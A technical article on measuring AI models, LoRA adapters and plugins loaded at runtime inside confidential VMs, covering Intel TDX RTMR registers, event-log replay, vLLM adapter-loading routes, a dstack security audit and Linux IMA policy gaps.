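# Measuring models, adapters and plugins loaded after a confidential virtual machine has booted

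## Why a boot measurement does not cover what an AI service loads later

A confidential virtual machine (VM) is one whose memory the processor protects from the computer that hosts it. On an ordinary cloud server, the host's software, and anyone who controls it, can read and alter everything inside a customer's VM. Processor features such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP block this access. Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* lists the aims as keeping the VM's private memory and registers secret and intact, and preventing the host from gaining privileges in the VM's kernel. The host can still deny the VM processor time or switch it off.

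AI companies use confidential VMs to run models on text that the companies should not see. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes how WhatsApp uses models in such machines to summarize messages. The processor supplies signed proof of the software that a confidential VM started with. But an AI service may then run for weeks and load new adapters, models and plugins during that time. Runtime measurement records those later loads as they happen, in a form that a remote party can check.

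### A client checks an inference service

Suppose a hospital wants to send patient notes to a language model that a company runs in a confidential VM on rented hardware. The host supplies nearly everything the VM starts with: the firmware, bootloader, kernel and kernel command line. Reshetova and Bilbao treat all of it as untrusted until someone has established its integrity. So the hospital's software (the client) makes some checks before it sends a prompt.

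These checks rely on measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of code, data or configuration, taken so that it can be reported. The hash has a fixed length, and changing one bit of the input gives a completely different hash. As the VM starts, the platform hashes the VM's initial memory contents to produce the launch measurement, which Intel calls MRTD and AMD calls MEASUREMENT (Imamura, 2026, *Attestable Audit*). Measurement can then continue up the boot chain. In the layered scheme described in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), each stage measures the next one before starting it.

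The client now sends the VM a nonce, which is a fresh random number, and gets back a quote, a signed statement of the VM's measurements with the nonce bound into it. A chain of certificates links the signature to the processor's maker. In the service Li, Ma and Yan built (*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, 2026), the VM hashes the nonce together with the public key of its encrypted connection and puts the result in the quote's report data, a 64-byte field that software in the VM can fill as it likes. The client then knows that the quote is recent and that its connection ends inside the VM it has just checked.

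Before launch, WhatsApp's service left the nonce out of its quote, according to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). An attacker who broke into one VM once could have saved its quote and connection keys, then used them to run a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed this by binding a random value from each connection into the quote.

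The verifier is whoever checks the quote, either the client itself or someone it relies on. In one arrangement Cohere documents for its models, an outside service checks the evidence and issues a signed token, which the deployment renews periodically. In either case, the verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are digests it has decided in advance to accept.

The source of those reference values varies. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes how a Stanford group computed and published the launch measurement of its own machine. WhatsApp's client compares measurements with a third party's ledger. Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential inference, builds its VM image from public source code and publishes the expected measurements in a public append-only log, so outsiders can rebuild the image and get the same digest. Imamura points out that when the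 software is closed, a match shows only that something with that digest is running. The verifier has to trust the supplier's description of that software.

All the checks pass, and the hospital sends its notes.

### What the launch measurement leaves out

A boot check can fail because of a small change in the boot records, but it can also miss the replacement of an entire model after boot. Before one of Li and colleagues' test runs, for example, an automatic update changed three entries in the bootloader's records, and the verifier did not release the adapter's decryption key.

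Tinfoil's *Attestation Architecture* explains that model weights load from disk after boot, "so the CPU does not measure them". Tinfoil links the weights to the boot measurements through a chain of hashes. It packs the weights into a read-only disk volume and computes a root hash over all the volume's blocks. The root hash goes into a configuration file, and the hash of that file goes into the kernel's command line, which the boot measurements cover. When the server later reads a block of weights, the kernel's dm-verity subsystem checks the block against the root hash.

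WhatsApp's service had a similar vulnerability that nobody had fixed. Trail of Bits found that its VMs read configuration files containing environment variables after the measurement was taken. A malicious insider at Meta could have set the variable LD_PRELOAD, which makes Linux load a chosen library into a program as it starts, and that library could have copied every message to another server. The VM's attestation quote would still have passed verification. Meta fixed this by restricting what the variables may contain and checking explicitly for dangerous ones. Checking unmeasured input this way is legitimate, but it suits a short text setting much better than several gigabytes of weights, whose effect nobody can judge by reading them.

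For weights, the simplest remedy is to choose them all before the first prompt and not change them afterwards. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the base model and its adapter once at startup and reuses the hash for every inference. Li and colleagues allow one base model and one adapter per VM. A service that can work within this restriction probably should, because a fixed set of artifacts is much easier to check than a changing one.

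A hash in the boot configuration can cover only files that existed when someone wrote the configuration, so an adapter that a customer trains next week will need a new configuration and a restart. In Li and colleagues' tests, the first worker was ready 92 to 200 seconds after a reboot, depending on the model and the run. That delay is tolerable once a month, but impractical for many services, such as those with hundreds of customers' adapters, and for training runs that produce new weights every few minutes.

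### What serving software loads while it runs

The commonest late arrival is the adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a base model. In the LoRA method (low-rank adaptation), a layer with weights $W_0$ and input $h$ computes

$$f(h) = W_0h + \lambda B(Ah)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. The base weights $W_0$ stay as they were, so one copy in memory can serve many adapters. The adapter that Li and colleagues made for a model with 0.6 billion parameters has 392 such matrices, spread over 28 layers.

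Whole models can also change after boot. NVIDIA's *RL Implementation Guide*, for engineers who serve a model while training it by reinforcement learning, covers pushing new weights into running workers without restarting the serving stack. SGLang, an open-source inference server, also has endpoints for updating weights. A fine-tuned model may bring its own tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the numbered pieces a model reads. If the tokenizer changes, the same prompt becomes different numbers, so Li and colleagues check the tokenizer's bytes as carefully as the weights.

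Plugins are riskier than adapters because they are code. vLLM's *Plugin System* describes how vLLM, another open-source inference server, finds functions that Python packages have registered and runs them in every process it creates, before that process does any work. The vLLM source code calls each function in turn. A plugin package installed after boot would therefore run the next time the server started a process. A bad adapter whose file format can't carry code gives bad answers, but a bad plugin can send the prompts elsewhere or interfere with whatever part of the server is supposed to do the measuring.

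*AttestLLM* (2025), a scheme for models on users' own devices, treats every late load as an attack. It monitors the memory pages of the model's program and blocks execution if any of them change, and the attacks it is meant to stop include added LoRA adapters. A service that swaps adapters on purpose would trigger such a block at every swap.

### One interface in detail: dynamic adapters in vLLM

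vLLM is a good case to look at closely, since confidential services already use it; Tinfoil runs it inside its protected machines. An operator can list adapters when the server starts. To add them later, the operator sets the environment variable `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING` to `True`, which opens the routes that vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* describes.

| Route | What sets it off | Effect |
|---|---|---|
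| `POST /v1/load_lora_adapter` | A request with `lora_name` and `lora_path` | Loads the adapter at that path under that name |
| The same, with `load_inplace` set to `true` | A request that reuses an existing name | Replaces the old weights and keeps the name |
| `POST /v1/unload_lora_adapter` | A request with `lora_name` | Removes the adapter |
| `lora_filesystem_resolver` | A prompt that names an adapter not yet loaded | Looks for a directory of that name and loads its contents |
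| `lora_hf_hub_resolver` | The same | Downloads the adapter from a listed repository on Hugging Face, a public model-sharing site |

The last two rows are resolver plugins, which let an ordinary user's prompt load an adapter without an administrator. According to vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins*, the plugin finds the files and checks that the adapter's configuration fits the base model, then the server loads the adapter, answers the prompt, and keeps the adapter available for later requests.

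None of these requests includes a hash of the weights. The caller supplies a name and a path, and the server's reply confirms the name. The server's list of models gives each adapter's name, location and base model. In the hospital example, the hospital verifies the quote at 9:00. At 9:05 the operator replaces version 1 of `my-adapter` with version 2, and at 9:06 the hospital sends a prompt that names `my-adapter`. The server answers it using the new weights. The launch measurement, the connection's key and the adapter's name are all unchanged, and a new quote at 9:06 wouldn't reveal the swap if it reported only what the VM booted with.

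Even the right adapter file can be loaded incorrectly. For mixture-of-experts models, which divide some layers into many specialised parts, vLLM has a mode that accepts adapters in two different layouts. The caller declares the file's layout, and vLLM doesn't check the declaration against the file. If the declaration is wrong, the model produces garbage outputs with no error.

The documentation warns against using runtime loading in production outside "an isolated, fully trusted environment". A confidential VM is isolated from the host, but that does not make it fully trusted. SGLang requires an administrator's key for its equivalent endpoints, which keeps strangers out. But the operator holds the key and is among the parties the hospital wanted protection from. vLLM's switch for runtime loading is an environment variable. If a service read its variables from an unmeasured file, as WhatsApp's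 did before the audit, its operator could turn on runtime loading without changing the launch measurement.

### Extending a register

What the verifier needs is a record of later loads that the operator can add to but can't rewrite. The usual tool is a measurement register with an unusual restriction: software can't set it to a value of its choosing. Software can only extend it, which means replacing the old value with a hash of the old value joined to a new digest:

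$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, d)$$

Here $d$ is the digest of the item about to load, $\|$ joins two values end to end, and $H$ is the hash function. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) gives the same formula for the 24 registers of a TPM, a security module in most PCs. On Intel TDX, the Linux kernel (2025) exposes four extendable registers, called RTMRs, alongside the read-only launch measurement. Some platforms have no such registers and need a substitute. The intended use is much the same everywhere. For example, *tsm* (Xing, 2025), a series of Linux patches, describes extending a container image's measurement into a register before running the image.

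A register holds one short value however many times software extends it, and nobody can recover the individual measurements from that value. The VM therefore keeps an event log in ordinary memory that lists the measurements in order. Xing's patches had no log. Kernel developers reviewing them objected to this, and one of them, James Bottomley, saw little use in writing to the registers without a log. To check a log, the verifier replays it. It starts from the register's initial value, applies the formula to each entry in order, and compares the result with the value in the quote.

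In a simplified example, digests have two digits instead of the 96 hexadecimal digits of a real RTMR value. The toy hash puts the old register value before the new digest to form a four-digit number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder. The register starts at 00. Adapter A has the digest 41 and adapter B has the digest 17.

| Order of loading | After the first load | After the second load |
|---|---|---|
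| A, then B | 0041 leaves 41 | 4117 leaves 43 |
| B, then A | 0017 leaves 17 | 1741 leaves 92 |

Suppose the service loaded adapter A and then adapter B, so the quote contains 43. An accurate log lists 41 and then 17, and replaying it gives 43. If the operator deletes the first entry to hide adapter A, the verifier's replay gives 17 and the verifier rejects the log. Deleting the second entry instead gives 41, and swapping the two gives 92, so the verifier rejects those logs too.

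The toy hash is insecure because the operator could replace both entries with a single false one, 43, which replays to the right value. The scheme depends on using a real hash function such as SHA-384, for which nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen output.

### Three questions that replay does not settle together

A successful replay of the log against the register shows only that the log is unaltered. Showing that the log contains every load, or which artifacts the service is using now, requires other evidence.

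If the toy service loads a further adapter, C, without extending the register, the register still holds 43, the log still lists only A and B, and the replay succeeds. The log is unaltered but incomplete, and the hardware does not detect the load. Birkholz and colleagues note that TPMs don't collect measurements themselves and depend on another component to supply them. Lacko and Švenda write that replay can verify a log's correctness, but that there is not yet a scalable and reliable way to verify its completeness. They were writing about booting, which is far more orderly than serving adapters. Even with no attacker involved, when they traced Linux systems with versions of the systemd startup software from 2020 to 2025, they found inconsistent measurements that made reliable attestation impossible on the affected systems.

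The loader, the software in the VM that reads an artifact, measures it and hands it to the inference engine, therefore has to ensure that the record is complete. If the loader is part of the boot image, the launch measurement covers it, and the verifier (or someone the verifier relies on) can read its source code and look for any route by which an artifact could reach the engine unrecorded. For vLLM, this means checking every row of the table above, as well as the plugins. The launch measurement therefore remains important after boot as evidence about the code that keeps the record. The loader also has to measure the bytes that the engine will actually use. Li and colleagues note that a file can change after software hashes it but before the engine reopens the same path, and their loader avoids this by passing the checked bytes directly from memory.

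A log that lists adapters A and B looks the same whether the server is still using both or has since unloaded A. In vLLM, each request selects a model or adapter through its `model` field, and the server can process requests for several adapters at the same time. For some multimodal models, the operator can also register an adapter that vLLM applies whenever a prompt contains, for example, audio, without the user naming it.

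Loading an adapter also doesn't guarantee that it affects the output. Li and colleagues ran models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on two prompts with the adapter's scaling factor $\lambda$ set to 2, then to 0, and then with the adapter disabled. The outputs changed when $\lambda$ was 2, but when it was 0 they matched the disabled runs token for token, even though the adapter was loaded and its tensors were valid. Two prompts is a tiny test, but the formula for $f(h)$ leads to the same conclusion, since a $\lambda$ of zero removes the adapter's term.

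A nonce shows that the VM signed its measurements after the client's request, but not when each measurement was taken. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that the machine's state may change immediately after it produces its evidence. Even if the hospital's 9:00 quote had included an extendable register and a complete log, and so had described the service correctly at 9:00, the operator could still have replaced the adapter at 9:05.

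## Intel TDX runtime measurement registers

On a machine with Intel TDX, software in the VM could have recorded the 9:05 adapter swap in a runtime measurement register (RTMR). Software can extend the four RTMRs, numbered 0 to 3, for as long as the VM runs, and every quote includes their values. If the loader had extended RTMR3 with the digest of version 2 before passing the file to vLLM, a quote requested at 9:06 would have contained a different RTMR3 value from the quote the hospital checked at 9:00.

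### The registers in a quote

Each RTMR holds 48 bytes, the length of a SHA-384 hash, and starts as all zeros. A quote also reports four static registers of the same size, which software in the VM can't change. The Linux kernel documentation lists their purposes.

| Register | Contents | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| MRTD | Hash of the VM's initial memory contents | The TDX module, while the host builds the VM |
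| MRCONFIGID | An identifier for configuration that the VM's owner did not define, such as that of the operating system | The host, when it creates the VM |
| MROWNER | An identifier for the VM's owner | The host, when it creates the VM |
| MROWNERCONFIG | An identifier for configuration that the owner did define, such as settings for one workload | The host, when it creates the VM |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Running hashes | Software in the VM, by extending them |

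The TDX module is Intel software that runs in a protected mode of the processor and manages the confidential VMs on a machine. It measures the initial memory, but it stores the three identifiers without checking what they mean. They are useful only if the verifier or software in the VM compares them with something. For example, an operator could have the host put the hash of a list of permitted adapters in MROWNERCONFIG, and a loader in the boot image could refuse any adapter not on the list. The list would then be fixed until the next restart, a limitation that the RTMRs avoid.

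### From a write in the VM to a signed quote

An ordinary program can't extend an RTMR directly, because only the VM's kernel may call the TDX module. Recording an adapter therefore takes several steps, and Xing's driver patch *virt* (2025) shows most of them.

1. The loader computes the adapter's SHA-384 digest and writes the 48 bytes to the file that Linux provides for RTMR3.
2. The kernel's TDX driver takes a lock and copies the digest to a buffer whose address is a multiple of 64, as the TDX module requires.
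3. The driver executes TDCALL, the processor instruction that calls the TDX module. It selects the function TDG.MR.RTMR.EXTEND and passes the buffer's address and the register's number, here 3.
4. The TDX module extends RTMR3 with the digest, using SHA-384 as the hash function.
5. When a client later sends a nonce, software in the VM requests a report with the nonce (or a hash that includes it) in the report data. The driver calls another function, TDG.MR.REPORT, which returns a 1,024-byte structure called a TDREPORT. It contains the report data, the static registers and all four RTMRs.
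6. Only software on the same machine can check a TDREPORT. The driver therefore asks the host to pass it to Intel's quoting enclave, a separate protected program, which checks it and signs a quote that anyone can verify.

The host can refuse to relay the report in step 6, but it is not involved in the extension. The driver uses one lock for extending and reporting, so the two calls never overlap. Firmware makes the same extend call while the VM boots. The firmware source that comes with the emulator QEMU also passes 48 bytes in an aligned buffer.

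The TDX module receives only a digest, not the adapter itself. If a loader sent it 48 random bytes, the call would still succeed. The register can therefore show that software in the VM supplied a certain digest, but the verifier has to rely on the loader's code to connect that digest to a real file.

### Why applications use RTMR3

The boot process conventionally uses the first three RTMRs. UEFI, the standard for PC firmware, assigns the numbered PCRs of a TPM to TDX registers, so that firmware written for a TPM has somewhere to put its measurements. Xu's firmware patch *OvmfPkg/TdTcg2Dxe* reproduces the assignment from version 2.10 of the standard:

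| TPM register | TDX register | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| PCR 0 | MRTD | The firmware |
| PCRs 1 and 7 | RTMR0 | Virtual hardware configuration and secure-boot settings |
| PCRs 2 to 6 | RTMR1 | The bootloader, or a kernel that the firmware starts directly |
| PCRs 8 to 15 | RTMR2 | The kernel's command line and initial files |
| None | RTMR3 | Whatever applications record |

No PCR maps to RTMR3, so firmware that follows the table leaves it at zero. An application's record then starts from a known value and doesn't depend on how the VM booted.

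That independence is valuable because boot records change for routine reasons. Dstack-TEE's *Releases*, the change log of a system for running containers in TDX VMs, describes a firmware upgrade that raised the number of events in RTMR0 from 13 to 17. The project's key-management service had reference values for the old firmware, so it rejected machines running the new one until a fix in May 2026. An application that had recorded its adapters in RTMR0 would have had to separate them from the firmware's 17 events. If it uses RTMR3, it can keep its own replay code and leave the firmware's events to someone else.

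The register numbers are easy to get wrong because tools count them differently. UEFI counts MRTD as register 0, so 3 in a firmware log means RTMR2, while 3 in the TDX module's extend call means RTMR3. Xu's patch corrected firmware that had mixed up the two. In Intel's *TdxMeasurementLib header file* (2025), the UEFI numbers stop at RTMR2, and 4 means an invalid register. Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running containers in confidential VMs, uses another scheme. According to its *Runtime Attestation* page, setting the measurement index to 17 on TDX usually extends RTMR3. Anyone configuring a verifier should check which numbering each tool uses.

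Linux doesn't enforce the division of registers between boot and applications. A code comment in the draft patch *x86/tdx* (2025) described user programs as extending only RTMR2 and RTMR3. The merged version dropped this restriction from the comment, and the driver makes all four registers writable. A program can therefore alter RTMR0 after boot. This can make a good VM fail its boot check, but it can't disguise bad firmware, because the program would have to find a digest that turns the register's current value into the expected one.

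### Recording one adapter on Linux

Since version 6.16, Linux has presented the registers as files in `/sys/devices/virtual/misc/tdx_guest/measurements/`. The file for RTMR3 is called `rtmr3:sha384`. Reading it returns the register's current value, and writing to it extends the register with the bytes written. A write must supply exactly 48 bytes, starting at offset 0. The kernel rejects a partial write with `EINVAL`.

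In the Linux kernel's 'tsm-for-6.16' merge, every user can read the RTMR files, but only the files' owner, normally root (the administrator account), can write to them. These commands, run as root, record a single-file adapter:

```
MR='/sys/devices/virtual/misc/tdx_guest/measurements/rtmr3:sha384'
LOG=/run/adapter-loads.log

D=$(sha384sum /srv/adapters/my-adapter.safetensors | cut -d' ' -f1)
echo "$D my-adapter" >> "$LOG"
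printf '%s' "$D" | xxd -r -p |
  dd of="$MR" bs=48 count=1 iflag=fullblock conv=notrunc
```

`sha384sum` prints the digest as 96 hexadecimal characters. The digest must be written to the register's file as 48 raw bytes, so `xxd` converts the characters and `dd` sends the bytes in one write. Running `xxd -p -c 48 "$MR"` afterwards prints the new register value, which is useful for debugging but proves nothing to the hospital because it is unsigned.

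For a signed value, the service needs a quote. Linux has had a common interface for requesting one since version 6.7, and on a TDX machine Linux kernel documentation (2023) gives its provider as `tdx_guest`. Here `report-data.bin` contains 64 bytes that include the client's nonce or a hash of it:

```
R=/sys/kernel/config/tsm/report/hospital
mkdir "$R"
cat report-data.bin > "$R/inblob"
cat "$R/outblob" > quote.bin
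```

A production loader would use a proper program instead of a shell script, and it would have to stop if the write failed. The extend call can fail, for example because the TDX module is busy. If the loader ignores the error and loads the adapter anyway, the log will contain an entry that the register lacks, and the service will fail its next check.

The commands write to the log before they extend the register so that the loader can recover from a crash between the two steps. Such a crash leaves one extra entry in the log. When the loader restarts, it can replay the log with and without the last entry, check which result matches the register, and repair the log. If the commands extended the register first, a crash could leave it with a value computed from a digest that was never recorded.

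### The log is the application's job

The Linux kernel does not store an event log for these registers. It caches their current values to speed up reads and refreshes the cache after a write. If an administrator has enabled it beforehand, the kernel can also emit a diagnostic message, called a trace event, for each successful write. Neither the cache nor the trace events give a verifier the list of digests it needs for replay.

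Xing (2024), in *[PATCH RFC 2/3] tsm*, proposed a log that the kernel would maintain without interpreting its entries. After a disagreement about log formats, Linux added support for the registers without this log. The firmware's boot log is in `/sys/firmware/acpi/tables/data/CCEL`, and one participant in the 2024 review of Xing's draft suggested limiting that file to events from before Linux starts. Adapters load after that point, so their loads need a separate log.

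In Confidential Containers, a program called the Attestation Agent keeps the log. Workloads send events to the agent, which records them and forwards the log to the project's verifier. The verifier compares the log with the hardware evidence. An operator has to enable this in the agent's configuration and open the agent's interface with a setting on the kernel command line. Having one program record events also keeps the log in the same order as the register extensions. If two loaders recorded events themselves at the same time, they could write their log lines in one order and extend the register in the other. The driver's lock protects only the register, so the loaders would need their own lock around both actions.

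A similar problem can occur when the service fetches a quote. If a loader records an adapter after the service gets the quote but before it copies the log, the client receives a log with one entry that the quote doesn't cover, and replay fails even though the service is honest. The service should hold the same lock while it gets the quote and copies the log.

The log in the example is in `/run`, which Linux keeps in memory. Restarting the VM clears the log and resets the registers. A log on a permanent disk would survive the restart, and its old entries would no longer match RTMR3 unless the loader started a new log.

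### What a hostile process can do to the record

Suppose an attacker gains root access inside the VM and can write to RTMR3. In the toy example, the register contained 43 after the service loaded adapter A (digest 41) and adapter B (digest 17). The attacker writes 17 again, and the toy hash turns 4317 into 49.

If the attacker doesn't log this write, the log still replays to 43 while the quote contains 49, so every verifier rejects the service. The operator can't undo the write, because the TDX module has no function for resetting the register and no feasible extension would bring back its earlier value. The VM needs a restart unless someone can discover what the attacker wrote and add it to the log. A single write can cause this, which seems a good reason to let very few programs write to the file.

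If the attacker logs the write, replay gives 49 and succeeds, but the log now has a second entry for adapter B even though nobody loaded B again. Suppose the service had switched from B to adapter C, and the loader had recorded C properly. With a false entry for B at the end of the log, a verifier that treats the last entry as the adapter in use would wrongly conclude that the service had gone back to B.

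The attacker still can't erase C, because a log without it would fail replay. Even an attacker who controls the kernel, and can therefore ignore file permissions, has to use the same extend call, but can load more adapters without recording them. The register protects entries the loader made before the break-in, but it can't guarantee that later entries are true or complete.

File permissions are therefore important. The loader can run as root, or under another account that owns the register's file, while the inference server runs as an ordinary user. A vLLM plugin runs inside the server's processes with the server's permissions, so it can write false entries if the server runs as root, but must first gain access to the file if the server is an ordinary user without it. The log file also needs protection, but damage to it is easier to repair because a good backup will replay correctly.

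### dstack, a deployed system that uses RTMR3

dstack, the container system with the firmware problem, comes from the company Phala Network. It shows how a deployed system uses RTMR3. Each VM boots a minimal operating system and starts Docker containers from a configuration file called `app-compose.json`. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025), based on a review by two consultants in May and June of that year, lists the events that the VM records in RTMR3 as it starts:

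| Event | Value |
|---|---|
| `system-preparing` | None |
| `app-id` | The application's identifier, by default taken from the hash of its first configuration file |
| `compose-hash` | SHA-256 hash of the current configuration file |
| `instance-id` | An identifier for this VM, derived from a random seed and the application's identifier |
| `boot-mr-done` | None |
| `system-ready` | None |

The VM records the first five events before it obtains its encryption keys, so a key server can inspect the record and refuse to release them. It adds `system-ready` once it has mounted its encrypted disk. dstack also uses one of the static registers, MRCONFIGID. If this register is not zero, the VM compares it with the configuration file's hash and stops if they differ.

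Two VMs that run the same application normally have different instance identifiers, and so different values in RTMR3. A verifier therefore can't check the register against a single reference value. It has to replay the log and then check the entries, accepting any instance identifier but only certain configuration hashes. The boot registers are more predictable, and the dstack tool `dstack-mr` can compute their expected values on a machine without TDX.

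All six events happen at startup, so an adapter that vLLM loads at 9:05 does not change RTMR3 by itself. In the version that zkSecurity reviewed, an application could record later events by sending an `EmitEvent` request to the guest agent, a dstack service inside the VM. The agent then extended RTMR3 with the event. Phala made this available from version 0.5.0 of the operating system and described it as an advanced feature. The loader has to send the request because dstack cannot detect when an inference server opens a new weights file.

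Applications can add events to the same register, so an application that can choose event names freely could emit a second `compose-hash` with a false value. To guard against this, a verifier can accept a configuration hash only if it appears before the `boot-mr-done` event, and treat everything after `system-ready` as the application's own claims.

dstack puts the evidence in the certificate for its encrypted connections. The certificate contains a quote and the event log, and the quote's report data identifies the connection's key, as in Li and colleagues' service. The client replays the log when it connects. The code that zkSecurity reproduces fetches the quote first and the log second. An application event that arrived in between would cause the mismatch described earlier, unless something else in dstack prevents it.

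The consultants reviewed dstack before Linux 6.16 came out. At the time, dstack disabled the kernel's standard TDX driver and used its own because its developers needed to extend RTMRs. According to Dstack-TEE, version 0.5.9, from April 2026, made that driver check the register number and restricted access to the runtime event log.

### What the audit found about RTMR3

zkSecurity found that RTMR3 covered the configuration file but not the container images named in it. If the file specified `repo/image:latest`, anyone with access to the image registry could replace the image under that name. On its next boot, the VM would download and run the new image while reporting the same `compose-hash`. zkSecurity recommended rejecting any image that the file did not identify by its digest. Phala agreed to make digests mandatory for production deployments, but in its documentation and examples rather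 than in code. An adapter's name can likewise refer to different weights over time, so the loader has to record a digest of the weights.

The consultants also found that RTMR3 did not cover two configuration files, `.sys-config.json` and `.user-config`, so a host could change them without affecting the quote. They rated this low severity, and Phala replied with documentation explaining why it considered those measurements unnecessary. That may be right for dstack, but an application that reads its adapter list from `.user-config` would have to measure the list.

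Encrypted environment variables had a more serious gap. The host could not read them, but anyone could obtain the public key that encrypts them, so a malicious host could replace them with its own values. dstack limited the damage by accepting only variables on a list in the measured configuration file. If that list included vLLM's switch for runtime adapter loading, the host could still set it. Phala expanded its security guide and planned to add authentication.

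In another case, the measurement was complete, but the key server in dstack's test setup released an application's keys without checking it. dstack's configuration file can contain a script that runs as root before the containers start, and `compose-hash` covers that script. Because the server did not check the hash, a malicious host could add a script, boot the VM, receive the application's existing keys and send them out. RTMR3 would have contained evidence of the change. Phala responded by extending the documentation for this setup.

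### TDX clouds that place a layer under the guest

Renting a TDX machine does not guarantee access to its RTMRs. Some clouds run a paravisor, a layer of software inside the confidential VM that runs beneath the customer's operating system and provides its virtual devices. The customer's kernel may then be unable to call the TDX module directly and be limited to the calls that the paravisor allows.

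In September 2024, a participant in the kernel discussion of Xing's draft wrote that Microsoft tends to do part of its attestation through a vTPM in its paravisor, OpenHCL, even on TDX, and would therefore have difficulty adopting an interface based on RTMRs. This suggests that customers on such machines probably can't extend RTMR3, though one remark in a discussion about something else is weak evidence, and Microsoft may have changed its design since.

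A VM can have both vTPM PCRs and TDX RTMRs, so the presence of a vTPM doesn't show whether the RTMRs are available. For example, Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* describes vTPM PCRs that its confidential VMs use for boot measurements, with those above PCR 7 left to the operating system or to platform-specific uses. A customer can't tell from that alone whether a TDX machine there will accept a write to RTMR3.

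A customer can quickly check whether a VM exposes the runtime measurement registers by starting it with Linux 6.16 or later and looking for the `measurements` directory. The driver that creates this directory loads only if the kernel recognises the machine as a TDX guest, so the directory will be missing on many paravisor systems. If the directory exists, the customer should still extend RTMR3 with a test digest, request a quote, and confirm that the quote contains the new value.

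## Linux IMA and the files of an AI service

In dstack, a loader has to report each adapter itself, because dstack doesn't detect when an inference server opens a weights file. The Linux kernel handles every request to open a file, so its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can hash the file, log the digest and extend a register before the program reads any of the contents. Measuring adapters this way would require no changes to vLLM.

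IBM engineers wrote IMA in the 2000s to track programs and system files, and its standard settings miss most of what an AI service loads after boot. IMA extends the PCRs of a TPM. Intel and Huawei have both written code to make it use other registers, such as the RTMRs of Intel TDX, but neither version appears to have reached the mainline kernel.

### From an open file to a register

IMA works through hooks, which are points where the kernel calls IMA's code before it carries on. Opening a file triggers the hook FILE_CHECK. The source files *ima_main.c*, by Sailer, Hallyn and colleagues, and *ima_queue.c*, by Hallyn, Sailer and Zohar, show what happens when vLLM opens an adapter:

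1. IMA checks that the adapter is a regular file and looks for a matching rule in its policy, the list of things to measure. If no rule matches, the open goes ahead unrecorded.
2. IMA checks whether another program has the file open for writing. If so, it logs a violation.
3. If IMA has already measured the file and the file hasn't changed since, it stops here.
4. Otherwise, the kernel reads the whole file and hashes it.
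5. IMA builds a record from the digest and the file's path. It discards the record if the log already contains an identical one.
6. IMA appends the record to the log and then extends PCR 10, holding one lock for both actions.
7. The open succeeds, and vLLM can read the file.

Step 6 takes the same precautions as the loader in the RTMR3 example, but a measurement never stops a program from opening a file. If the TPM returns an error, IMA writes an audit message and still lets the program open the file. The log then contains a record that the PCR doesn't include.

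vLLM has to wait during step 4. If the kernel hashes one gigabyte per second, a 140-gigabyte model delays the server by 140 seconds, while a typical adapter takes well under a second.

The log is in `/sys/kernel/security/integrity/ima/`, in a binary and a text version. In the common format, called `ima-ng`, a text record looks like this (with invented, shortened digests):

```
10 91f3...c2 ima-ng sha256:5be0...7d /srv/adapters/my-adapter.safetensors
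```

The binary version of this record takes up 123 bytes. IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log* describes the fields:

| Field | Content in this example | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| PCR index | 10 | 4 |
| Template hash | SHA-1 hash of the last two fields | 20 |
| Template name length | 6 | 4 |
| Template name | `ima-ng` | 6 |
| Template data length | 85 | 4 |
| File digest | A length, the algorithm's name and the file's SHA-256 hash | 44 |
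| File name | A length and the path | 41 |

IMA doesn't extend the PCR with the file's own digest. It hashes the last two fields together and extends the PCR with the result:

$$d = H(\text{file digest field} \,\|\, \text{file name field})$$

A TPM can keep several banks of PCRs, each with a different hash function. For the SHA-256 bank, some kernels compute $d$ with SHA-256, and others pad the 20-byte SHA-1 template hash with 12 zero bytes. A verifier has to know which method the kernel uses, or replay will fail on a valid log.

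Because $d$ covers the path, nobody can change the path in a record without breaking replay. The path is still weak evidence about the file, since a program may have reached the file through a link. A verifier should identify an adapter by its digest and use the path only to investigate problems.

### What the standard policy misses

IMA has no rules unless someone chooses a policy, normally with an option on the kernel command line. The usual choice is `ima_policy=tcb` (trusted computing base). Its rules, listed in the IMA documentation's *IMA Policy*, cover every program that runs, every file that a program maps into memory as executable code, and every file that root opens for reading, as well as kernel modules, firmware and new IMA policies.

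Model weights are data, so the rules about executable code don't apply to them. Many servers map weights files into memory instead of copying them, but they do so without execute permission, and IMA's memory-mapping hook skips mappings that lack it. The server still has to open a file before mapping it, so FILE_CHECK can measure the adapter at that point.

Under `tcb`, the FILE_CHECK rules match only files that root opens. They don't match files opened by an inference server that runs as an ordinary user, as it should to keep plugins away from the measurement registers. The table shows the results for files on an ordinary disk.

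| Action | Hook | Recorded if the server runs as root | Recorded if it runs as another user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a program | BPRM_CHECK | Yes | Yes |
| Load a plugin's compiled library | MMAP_CHECK | Yes | Yes |
| Import a plugin's Python source | FILE_CHECK | Yes | No |
| Read or map weights | FILE_CHECK | Yes | No |
| Receive weights over the network | None | No | No |

The Python row reflects the fact that Python opens a plugin's source files as data and then interprets them, even though the plugin is code. An interpreter can use the `AT_EXECVE_CHECK` flag to request that Linux check a script as if it were a program, and IMA can measure the script during that check. Linux doesn't perform this check unless the interpreter requests it.

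A hostile compiled plugin can also evade the rules by mapping a library without execute permission and adding the permission later. IMA can't hash the file then because of the kernel's locking order. It can refuse the change only if the policy also enforces file integrity for mapped code, which `tcb` doesn't do.

A loader that runs as root and hashes each adapter before vLLM opens it would produce a record under the `tcb` policy. That record covers only the loader's read, so the log would miss a file swapped in between that read and vLLM's.

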